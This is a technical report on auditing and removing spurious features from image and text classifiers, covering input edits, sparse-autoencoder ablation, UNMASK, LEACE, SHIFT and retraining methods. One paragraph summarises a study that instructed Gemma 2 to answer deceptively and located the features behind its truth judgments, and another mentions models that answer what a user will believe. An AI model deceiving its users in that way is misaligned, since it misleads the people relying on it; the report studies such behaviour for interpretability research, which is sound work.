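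Unnatural edits can make the model seem to rely on a tag more or less than it does. A pasted tag may cover part of the lung or leave a sharp border unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to that. Pasting a meaningless mark of the same size in the same place gives a baseline. If the mark also changes the prediction to "sick" on 30% of scans, only the changes beyond that 30% are evidence that the model relies on the tag. The model may also fail to respond to a poor imitation of a tag it does rely on. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem because they had planted the feature themselves and could add exactly what the model had seen in training.

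### Removing the feature and keeping the meaning

The reverse test removes the feature from inputs that have it and leaves everything relevant to the label in place. If the model's confidence in the linked class falls, the model was using the feature.

Removing a feature and adding it can give different results when the input contains the same information twice. If hospital A's tag appears in two corners of a scan, removing or occluding one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but adding one to a scan without tags changes it. An auditor who only tests removal would wrongly report that the model uses no shortcut.

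Removing a candidate feature without changing the meaning is harder in text than in images. Painting over a corner tag leaves the lesion unchanged, but deleting "never" from "she never smoked" reverses the sentence. A model that handles negation correctly should then change its answer, and the auditor would mistake that change for reliance on a shortcut. Each edit therefore needs a separate check that the correct label is still the same.

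### Ablating the feature inside the network

When nobody can edit the feature in the input, the auditor can ablate it in the activations. With an SAE, this means subtracting the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of features,

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i\in S} f_i\,v_i ,$$

and letting the rest of the network run on from $\tilde h$. Removing anything at all may disturb a network, so the auditor compares the result with the effect of removing the same number of random features.

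Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on Gemma 2 in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that predicts truth from its activations. They ranked the SAE's features once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the answer responded to small changes in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

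The team counted these flips only because the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. An ablation that breaks the model would change its answers regardless of what the features encoded. The size of the gap is less certain. When the team chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared features flipped 12% of answers and removing the probe's own features flipped 8.5%. The random control is also weak, because most SAE features are at zero on any given input, so removing random ones often removes nothing. A stricter control would remove random features that are as active as the ones being tested.

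The ablated direction may also encode more than the concept the auditor meant to remove. In the two-hospital data, a concept vector for the tag can point almost as much toward the lesion as toward the tag, so ablating it would disturb even a model that ignores the tag. If an ablation has no effect, that is weak evidence by itself that the model ignores the concept. The feature may never fire when the concept is present, as with Bal's silent matches, or the network may carry the same information along a backup pathway. Adding the tag to the scan avoids the problem of backup pathways, because the edit reaches every pathway at once.

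### UNMASK, a search that never looks inside the model

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines several of these tests in an automatic procedure for text classifiers. Its main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The paper audits BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained on this task.

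The search started with GPT-4o, which read 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, producing 625 candidates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each line of code matched its description, and the software merged near-duplicates, which left 172 candidates.

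To narrow the list, the software then tests on one part of the data whether each rule and label occur together more often than expected by chance, limiting the false discovery rate to 5%. It repeats the test on the rest of the data and keeps only rules with an *odds ratio* of at least 1.5. One rule fires when the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, including "never". Contradictions make up 53% of the pairs where it fires (odds of 1.13 to 1) and about 28% of the other pairs (0.39 to 1). Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.86. The paper's introduction attributes this figure to "never" alone, but its detailed results give it for the whole rule.

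An odds ratio of 2.86 shows that people who wrote contradictions for MNLI often used negation, but it is calculated from the dataset alone and can't show whether BERT relies on negation. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore tested the ten highest-scoring rules on the models in two ways.

The screening test uses training pairs that match a rule's pattern but don't have the label linked to it, such as a pair whose hypothesis contains "never" but doesn't contradict its premise. A rule passes if a model predicts the linked label, here "contradiction", more often on these pairs than on comparable pairs without the pattern. All ten rules passed on both models.

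In the stricter edit test, GPT-4o rewrites each pair to remove the pattern but keep the label. The rule's code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the new pair's label without being told the answer. In one pair about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o changed "no one knows this construction style" to "this construction style is unknown" and made similar changes elsewhere, and the two sentences still contradicted each other. A rule counts as used if the edits lower the probability of the linked label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. Nine of the ten rules met this standard on BERT and six did on RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten.

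| Rule | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average fall on BERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words appear in both sentences | Implied | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Used | Used |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Used | Used |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Used | Used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | Used | Not confirmed |
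| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The rule with the highest odds ratio failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that models don't always use a strongly correlated pattern, but the result is weak evidence that these models ignore this one. Only 27 usable pairs contained the pattern, and a test that small would detect an effect of the observed size about a third of the time.

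### How far to trust the edits

A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and judged that 45 had clearly kept their label. In the other five, the edit had softened the meaning, for instance from "never" to "rarely". This rate matters because the measured effects are small. If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into something else, a perfectly accurate model's probability of "contradiction" would fall by up to 10 points on average, more than the 7.9 points measured for negation. For at least one rule, which pairs "there is" with "no", the RoBERTa results make it less likely that changed labels explain the effect. RoBERTa was given the same edited pairs as BERT, and its probabilities hardly changed. RoBERTa is the more accurate of the two, so its probabilities should also have changed if the edits had altered the meaning.

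A pair often contains several patterns, and the editor removes them together, so each fall is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the procedure on film reviews, where it proposed words such as "terrible" and "superb". Five rules on one dataset and eight on another had enough examples to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. They present this as the correct result, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. But the edit test is meant to measure whether the model uses a feature, and a sentiment classifier can hardly work without sentiment words. Redundancy is a likelier explanation, since a review that has to stay negative without "terrible" will contain other complaints. When they instead erased the directions for these features from the activations, accuracy on one dataset fell from 92% to 72%. The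 erasure may have removed more than the listed words, but the drop suggests that the model used information that the edits had failed to isolate.

The same thing happened on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. Removing all the detected patterns together confirmed all ten rules on both models, but removing only interjections had no significant effect on BERT.

### Repairs built from the rules

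Each rule is a line of code, so it can sort the training data into groups without human labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to retrain the models, then tested them on data where the shortcuts fail. One such dataset, HANS, contains sentence pairs that share many words whether or not one implies the other. BERT scored 52.4% on HANS before retraining, barely above guessing, and 65.0% after the best retraining method. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained about 4 points.

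On CivilComments, the best repair was deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups. It raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% on BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% on RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava compare these results with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported using hand-labelled groups. The rules recovered six of the eight identities in those labels, including "Muslim" and "black", but not "male" or "female".

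These gains provide little evidence about the value of testing for use. Dropping the interjection rule, which had failed when tested alone, changed BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Dropping it did not improve RoBERTa. A developer who cared only about this repair could have skipped the edits, but an auditor would still need them to report what a model relies on.

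### A rival for interpretability methods

UNMASK finds candidates in the data and tests them through the model's inputs and outputs, without reading activations. The MNLI run cost about $10 in language-model fees. There is little reason to prefer an interpretability method that needs a trained SAE and hours of inspection unless it finds shortcuts that UNMASK misses. These could include shortcuts based on topic or writing style, which are hard to express in the line of code UNMASK uses for a candidate.

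UNMASK has a more serious weakness in the cases where auditors most need help. The screening test needs counterexamples, which have the feature but not the linked label, so a rule can't pass if every tagged scan in a dataset is from a sick patient. A few counterexamples may not be enough either, because the screen uses training data and the model may have memorised them. An earlier filter discards any rule that fires on more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that the rule is part of the label's definition. Hospital A's tag appears on 98% of the sick scans in the two-hospital data, so a version of UNMASK for images would discard it before testing any model. The filter is optional, and an auditor could also skip the screen and go directly to the edits, which create counterexamples, but Ravuru and Srivastava have not tested that version.

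### Who decides that a feature is spurious

Even a test that confirms the model uses a feature doesn't show whether it should. UNMASK treats insults as spurious in CivilComments, where removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" together with the other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect in the study. The same paper treats "terrible" as part of the task in film reviews. A moderator could reasonably argue that insults are just as much a part of the task of identifying toxic comments.

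Adebayo and colleagues leave the decision to people with expertise in the task, but experts can disagree, for example about whether a model should use a patient's age. Many diseases are more common in older people, and doctors take age into account, so one radiologist might want a chest model to do the same. Another might object that the model would then miss fluid around the lungs of a 25-year-old. Brown and colleagues call the use of age a shortcut only when it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. In their original data, models that encoded less information about age were slightly fairer but performed worse overall. The two radiologists could accept these results and still disagree about whether to remove age, because one gives more weight to overall accuracy and the other to young patients whose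 illness the model would miss.

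## Removing a feature by editing the model's activations

Once a test has shown that a model relies on a spurious feature, the developer can remove that feature from the activations each time the model runs. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it needs no retraining and the developer can undo it. It is hard to remove the spurious feature without also removing the intended one, especially when the data contain few examples of one without the other.

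### Projecting out a concept vector

Anders and colleagues call their method *projective class artifact compensation*, or P-ClArC. The developer collects inputs with and without the spurious feature and fits a concept vector $v$, scaled to length 1, at one layer. An extra step after that layer then replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v + (v\cdot z)\,v ,$$

where $z$ is the average of the activations for inputs without the feature. The subtraction deletes whatever lies along $v$, and the last term puts back the amount that is normal for a clean input. Suppose untagged scans lie at about 2 along the tag's direction and tagged scans at 5. The edit moves every scan to 2, so later layers can't use this position to identify the hospital. Moving every scan to 0 would hide the hospital equally well, but it would give the later layers a value they have never seen.

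If the next step is a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the developer can build the edit into the classifier:

$$w' = w - (w\cdot v)\,v, \qquad b' = b + (w\cdot v)(v\cdot z).$$

The classifier stops responding to movement along $v$, and the offset changes so that clean inputs keep roughly the same scores. This works only if every other concept lies at right angles to $v$, which Anders and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

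### When the two directions overlap

Let $u$ be the direction for the lesion, also of length 1, and suppose its cosine with $v$ is 0.6. Projecting out $v$ turns $u$ into $u - 0.6v$. A model that measures the lesion along $u$ now responds to it with strength

$$u\cdot(u-0.6v) = 1-0.6^2 = 0.64 ,$$

so it keeps 64% of its original response. In general it keeps $1-c^2$ for a cosine of $c$, which is 91% at 0.3 but only 19% at 0.9.

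Restoring the lost 36% can cause false positives. Suppose the developer computed $z$ from untagged scans that all show a full lesion, so that $v\cdot z = 0.6$. An untagged scan with a full lesion still scores 1 after the edit, but a healthy scan rises from 0 to 0.36. If the model reports "sick" above 0.5, it still classifies both correctly. But a scan with a harmless shadow that looks 30% like a lesion rises from 0.3 to 0.55, so the model wrongly reports that patient as sick.

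A badly estimated concept vector does more damage. For example, the two-hospital data gave the vector (1, 0.96) for the tag instead of (1, 0). The earlier model $f = 3\cdot\text{tag} + 1\cdot\text{lesion}$ has the weights (3, 1), and projecting out (1, 0.96) changes them to about (0.94, −0.98). The edited model still uses the tag, and a lesion now shifts its prediction towards healthy. Projecting out the correct vector, which the developer can get from pasted tags, changes the weights to (0, 1), as intended.

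### Linear concept erasure

A projection removes one direction, but another linear classifier may still be able to predict the concept from what remains. The stricter goal of *linear concept erasure* is that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, for convex losses, which include the usual training losses for classifiers, this goal is met exactly when inputs with and without the concept have the same average activations. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average loss on inputs with the same label is never lower than its loss on their average activations. If both groups have the same average, the classifier's output at that average is a constant guess that does at least as well as the classifier itself.

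Many edits make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure, the method that gives the paper its name, is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d}\;d ,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The fraction estimates how much of the concept the input contains, and the edit moves the activations back along $d$ by that amount. P-ClArC uses one vector both to measure the concept and to subtract it. LEACE can measure in one direction and subtract in another, which is why it needs a smaller change.

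The guarantee covers the data used to compute the formula, which leads to a poor repair in the two-hospital data. For example, in a layer with one activation for the tag and one for the lesion, each 0 or 1, LEACE sets the tag's activation to 0.5 for every scan and changes the lesion's activation as follows.

| | Scans | Lesion activation before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 490 | 1 | 0.52 |
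| Sick, hospital B | 10 | 1 | 1.48 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 10 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 490 | 0 | 0.48 |

Scans from both hospitals now average exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. But the gap between a typical sick scan and a typical healthy one has shrunk from 1 to 0.04, so a little noise in the lesion detector would hide the difference. LEACE removed most of the lesion's signal because, in these data, a lesion is a good predictor of which hospital a scan came from.

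The edited activations also still contain information about the hospital. A random scan from hospital A has a higher lesion activation than a random scan from hospital B 96% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still rank one group above another even when the groups' averages are equal. The paper also distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each task label. Among sick patients, the activation is 0.52 at one hospital and 1.48 at the other, so it identifies the hospital perfectly.

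If the tag and the label match on every scan, LEACE deletes the lesion along with the tag. A variant, SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also analyses, erases the concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. It can't help here, because it would have to remove and preserve the same covariance. Pasting tags onto scans regardless of diagnosis again solves the problem, because LEACE then removes only the tag.

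Making the averages equal also doesn't stop a nonlinear network from detecting the tag. If an activation were either −1 or 1 for tagged scans and 0 for untagged scans, both averages could be 0, but the absolute value would still reveal the tag. The LEACE paper argues that networks seem to store features in linear subspaces, so nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary. It also describes *concept scrubbing*, which applies the erasure at every layer in turn, and uses it to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech.

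### SHIFT

P-ClArC and LEACE both need examples labelled for the spurious feature. SHIFT, the procedure that Marks and colleagues used to delete gender features, is meant for developers who don't have separate labels of this kind. The name is short for *Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming*, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Find the circuit of SAE features that explains the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
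2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data with those features still removed.

SHIFT was tested on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could do equally well by recognising either profession or gender. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear model on the activations of Pythia-70M.

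The circuit contained 67 features. The researchers interpreted them with the help of The Pile, a large general collection of text, and judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They used no labelled examples beyond the original training data.

| Method | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
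| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 SAE features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Oracle trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the gender paired with that profession in training, and a classifier that ignored gender would score 50%. Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns also show how much accuracy the edit lost on biographies that fit the training pattern. The original classifier was right on 99% of these biographies and 25% of those that broke the pattern. SHIFT changed these figures to 93% and 85%, so the ablation also removed some useful information about professions. Retraining raised them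 to 95% and 91%.

Retraining could have made the classifier rely on gender again, since gender still predicted every training label. The improvement suggests that too little information about gender remained for this to happen.

The other rows compare SHIFT with alternatives. *Concept bottleneck probing* gives the classifier only a list of similarities between the text's activations and a set of concept vectors. It also needs no counterexamples, but it did worse than SHIFT. Marks and colleagues tried applying SHIFT to individual neurons and gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then used the balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't use, to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, but this still did much worse than SHIFT.

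Choosing 55 SAE features in the same way gave the same overall accuracy as SHIFT but lower accuracy in the worst group. The researchers' judgments were therefore at least as good as an automatic choice that used gender labels. But they had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for, so the result doesn't show how well a person would recognise an unfamiliar spurious feature.

### Whether the task was too easy

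Critics of the experiment accept that SHIFT worked but argue that Bias in Bios is too simple a test to show that SHIFT needed SAEs. Biographies reveal gender through individual words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", and the classifier averages the activations over every word, so these words affect its answer directly.

The critics repeated the experiment but ablated only ten of the 55 SAE features, all just after the embedding, where the model has looked up each word but hasn't yet combined it with its neighbours. Accuracy was 85.6% overall and 72.3% in the worst group, close to SHIFT's results with all 55 features. Ablating only the other 45 features gave 84% overall and 58.5% in the worst group.

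They also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a classifier on the model's first layer without using an SAE. It reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. The same method gave 86.5% on the fourth layer, which SHIFT used. With a different language model, a classifier that used only the word embeddings reached 92.7% after the same deletions, so the task hardly requires a language model.

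SHIFT's defenders accept these results. They point out that someone has to suspect gender before deleting gendered words, while a person reading the circuit could notice the role of gender without suspecting it first. However, they call this a minor advantage and are unsure whether interpretability is useful for discovering unknown correlations.

The main argument for SHIFT is that it can remove a correlation the developer knows about but lacks the data to correct. A developer may know that nearly every sick patient in the data came from hospital A but have no way to obtain sick patients from hospital B. Most repair methods need labelled examples that separate the disease from the hospital, whereas SHIFT needs only a person who can recognise which features represent the hospital.

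SHIFT doesn't need labelled counterexamples, but neither does deleting words from biographies, so Bias in Bios can't show that SHIFT has this advantage over simpler methods. The case for SHIFT depends on features that nobody can delete from the input. For example, a language model might give an answer because it is true or because the user will believe it, and no list of words distinguishes these reasons. SHIFT's defenders concede that it may have worked on the biographies only because ablating the features had nearly the same effect as deleting the words. If so, it would probably fail wherever deleting words fails.

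The experiment with the other 45 features is weak evidence against that explanation. It used none of the features just after the embedding, and accuracy on the worst group still rose from 24.4% to 58.5%. But those later features may also depend mostly on gendered words, so only a harder task can settle the question. Sceptics also think developers can usually collect the missing examples, given how much effort an SAE takes. That is probably true for a hospital that could request more scans, but not for a company whose human raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing one.

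### Scoring SAEs by what they can remove

*Aligned Training* beat standard SAEs on the *Spurious Correlation Removal* score, a feature-deletion benchmark based on SHIFT. The score is part of SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) also describe a related test in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. This test covers several classes at once and checks that deleting the features for one class doesn't affect the others.

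The training method from *Aligned Training* outperformed standard training on Pythia-160M at every setting. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, standard training did slightly better when the SAE used about 110 or fewer features at a time. Above that, the new method did better, by a growing margin. *Aligned Training* suggests that its method helps more as the SAE becomes more selective, but on Gemma the method helped more as the SAE used more features and so became less selective.

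These comparisons can help a developer choose an SAE, but they don't address the dispute over SHIFT. A higher score means that one SAE separates the two concepts better than another, not that either is better than deleting words.

Developers often compress a model before deployment, for example by setting many of its weights to zero, and an SAE trained on the original might not work on the compressed version. Gupte and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B after removing half of the weights in their main components. The original SAEs still worked, though slightly less well than SAEs trained on the compressed models. An auditor could therefore probably reuse the original SAE, but should repeat any ablation on the compressed model because people will use that version.

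### Removing stereotypes from Gemma

Some applications need a model to recognise a property in one context and ignore it in another. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, studied this in Gemma-2-9B, a language model about 130 times the size of Pythia-70M. They asked Gemma to assign a gender or race to names, which give some evidence for the answer, and to professions, where the answer is a stereotype. They also asked what level of education each profession requires.

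They ablated the top 100 SAE features in each layer, chosen either by their effect on the model's answer or by their correlation with a demographic category. They measured bias by how far the answers were from a reference distribution, which was an even split for gender and race and US labour statistics for education. A negative change in the table means less bias.

| Features ablated | Change in bias | Change in accuracy on names |
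|---|---|---|
| Gender features from the names task, chosen by effect | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race features from the names task, chosen by effect | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race features from the professions task, chosen by correlation | little improvement | −14.5% |
| Education features, chosen by effect | +75.5% | |
| Education features, chosen by correlation | −30.7% | |

The first two rows support the idea that a model can lose a stereotype without losing the ability to recognise a group. The improvement for gender is small, though. If the model assigned one profession to men 90% of the time, a 6.1% reduction on this measure would lower that to about 89%. Most professions didn't change, and the average improved because of a few, including cooks and chief executives. Racial bias changed more, decreasing for engineers and sheriffs but increasing for janitors and carpenters.

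The education result shows how an ablation can backfire. After Shan and Mueller removed the features with the largest effects, the model answered "Bachelor's degree" for almost any profession. It had lost the information it used to tell professions apart, so it gave a common answer. Choosing features more strictly could also backfire. Ablating only those that ranked high by both effect and correlation increased race bias by more than 95% in one case, even though the model still recognised names.

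Many of the influential features responded to formal or technical language instead of words about race or gender. Deleting demographic words from the input would therefore miss them, so this is a better setting than Bias in Bios for showing that feature ablation can do more than word deletion. But a person following SHIFT might keep a feature for technical language, since it looks relevant to a question about professions. Shan and Mueller selected features automatically, so their study doesn't test how a person would judge such features.

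### Editing an image model

Marks and colleagues took the idea for SHIFT from work by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. That team interpreted CLIP's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of an image, and ablated the undesirable ones. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues later tried the same approach with SAE features in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025).

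They used the bird photographs described earlier, in which the background is spurious, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is a spurious clue to gender. They selected features that were more active on average when the spurious property was present and set them to zero. They then chose the selection threshold by measuring overall and worst-group accuracy on validation data.

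The edit raised accuracy in the worst group from 22.4% to 24.6% on the birds and from 77.8% to 81.1% on the portraits. The portrait percentages fit a worst group of 180 images, which would mean the edit corrected six of them. When the team allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four percentage points, accuracy in the worst group reached 36.6% on the birds and 86.7% on the portraits. Ablating CLIP's own neurons in the same way did not improve accuracy in the worst bird group.

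These gains are modest, especially given that they come from the best of several SAEs and layers. Choosing the threshold this way also requires labels for the spurious property and enough counterexamples to measure the worst group. A developer who has both could instead use the simpler remedies from the start of this report.

Joseph and colleagues had more success with *typographic attacks*, in which someone writes a misleading word on an image, such as "tiger" on a photograph of something else. As with a hospital tag, the model responds to writing unrelated to the object. The team made their own examples by adding text to ordinary photographs, so the original and altered photographs differed only in the writing. They then ablated 495 of the SAE's 49,152 features.

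The SAE edit raised accuracy on three collections of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points. An existing defence, which adds a learned token to the text side of CLIP, scored 73%, 66% and 83%, so the SAE edit was better on only one collection. The two together scored 73%, 67% and 88%. The experiment is useful to a developer dealing with a visible tag because the team could choose the features without naturally occurring counterexamples.

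## Removing a feature by retraining

Retraining, unlike editing the activations, changes the weights that made the model respond to the hospital tag. More training on the same data wouldn't help, because relying on the tag would still reduce the model's loss. The developer therefore has to use the audit's finding to change the training, for instance by penalising the model for relying on the tag or by adding examples in which the tag points to the wrong answer.

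### Penalising attribution in the wrong place

The oldest of these methods penalises a model for responding to parts of the input that shouldn't matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have a person mark those parts in a mask $A$, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if value $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

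Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives label $k$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and the $\theta_i$ are the weights. The first term rewards right answers and the last discourages large weights. The middle term grows when a tiny change in a marked pixel would change the model's probabilities.

With two labels, the derivative inside the brackets equals $(1-2p)$ times the derivative of the log odds, where $p$ is the probability of "sick". The earlier model computes 3·tag + 1·lesion and outputs "sick" when the score is above 2. If we treat the score minus 2 as the log odds, a scan with both features has log odds of 2, so $p$ is 0.88 and the penalty for using the tag is (0.76 × 3)² ≈ 5.2, before multiplying by $\lambda_1$. The penalty would be zero for a model that ignored the tag. But it is also zero on any scan where $p$ is exactly 0.5, so it acts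 mainly on scans where the model is confident.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square corresponded to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieves on digits without squares.

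The developer has to choose $\lambda_1$ without shifted data. Accuracy on the usual validation set would be highest with no penalty, because the shortcut still works there. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the error term are about the same size. In their test, accuracy peaked at that point and changed little when $\lambda_1$ was ten times larger or smaller.

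Marking images takes time. On a toy problem, the researchers needed about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, before the network switched to the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

They also propose a version for developers who don't know what to mark. It trains a model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second model with a penalty on those inputs, and repeats the process. An expert then compares the models and picks the one with the most sensible strategy. On the digits, the second model ignored the squares enough to match the network trained without them, although some models in later rounds relied on the squares again. Comparing several strategies may be easier than noticing a fault in one, but the expert still has to choose because every model may do well on the available data.

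As Anders and colleagues warned, a model can satisfy such a penalty by using another trace of the hospital or by changing only its maps. The mask also requires the spurious feature to be confined to part of the image. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) brightened some of the hand X-rays used to train a network to estimate bone age, so that brightness predicted one age group. Brightness affects the whole image, so the mask had to cover everything, including the bones. Accuracy on brightened test images was 49.8% both before and after the repair.

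### Penalising a direction instead of a region

Dreyer and colleagues' own method, RR-ClArC (short for *Right Reason class artifact compensation*), penalises a direction in the activations. The developer computes a concept vector $v$ for the spurious feature and adds this term to the training loss:

$$L_{RR} = \big(\nabla_h\,[\,m\cdot s(h)\,]\cdot v\big)^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $s(h)$ is the list of label scores, and $m$ selects which scores to protect. This is the square of the quantity that TCAV computes. It is zero when a small move along the tag's direction leaves the selected scores unchanged. The developer needs to say only whether each image contains the feature, not where it is. Training must leave the layers up to and including this one unchanged, because otherwise $v$ might stop pointing at the tag.

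On the brightened X-rays, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 49.8% to 77.7%, with no loss on ordinary X-rays. Across three networks and four datasets, it had the highest accuracy on images with the spurious feature every time, though it tied once. Accuracy on clean images usually fell slightly, and by 5.5 percentage points in the worst case. The researchers had planted the feature in three of the four datasets.

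A developer can choose $m$ to remove a feature from one label and keep it for another. In one experiment, a network had learned to associate a printed timestamp with the tench, a kind of fish. RR-ClArC removed the association for that label only. P-ClArC, which edits the activations for all labels at once, also lowered accuracy on related labels such as "digital clock".

An inaccurate concept vector leads to a poor repair. Dreyer and colleagues compared each vector with the change in activations when they added the feature to an image. On VGG-16, vectors made from a linear classifier's weights had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with that change, while vectors made from the covariance between the activations and the yes-or-no labels had a similarity above 0.9. With yes-or-no labels, the covariance points in the same direction as the difference between the average activations for the two labels.

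In the two-hospital data, that difference gave the misleading vector (1, 0.96), because most tagged scans also show a lesion. The developer can avoid this by using only scans from sick patients, which all show a lesion with or without hospital A's tag. The difference then becomes (1, 0), but the average for untagged scans comes from ten patients. If every sick patient's scan had the tag and no healthy patient's did, the developer would have to paste tags onto scans.

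### Refitting the last layer

A network may have learned to detect the lesion but given the tag too much weight in its final decision. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, relies on this possibility. The developer refits only the last layer, using a small set of examples in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. For example, the last layer might give a weight of 3 to an activation for the tag and 1 to an activation for the lesion. Because the tag predicts nothing in the new set, refitting shifts the weight to the lesion. This can take only minutes on a single graphics processor, even for large networks.

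The audit identifies the feature that the developer must balance. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that the refit requires a small dataset with equal groups. The smallest group therefore limits the size of the others. With ten sick patients from hospital B, the developer can use ten scans from each of the four groups, or 40 of the 1,000. These should preferably be scans that weren't used in training.

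Refitting the last layer can't recover a feature that has disappeared by then. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observe that networks sometimes discard important attributes in earlier layers. They selected features from all the layers and refit a classifier on them, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

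### Adding generated counterexamples

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) creates the missing examples. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to alter each training image just enough to change the classifier's answer. The altered image is called a *counterfactual*. A teacher who knows the subject then judges whether the correct label has changed too.

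Suppose the generator changes the classifier's answer for a hospital B scan from "healthy" to "sick" by drawing hospital A's tag on it. A radiologist can see that the lungs are still healthy, so the developer labels the altered scan "healthy" and adds it to the training data, which has few scans of healthy patients with hospital A's tag. If the generator had drawn a lesion instead, the radiologist would agree with the new answer and the developer would discard the scan. After going through the whole dataset, the developer retrains the classifier and can repeat the process.

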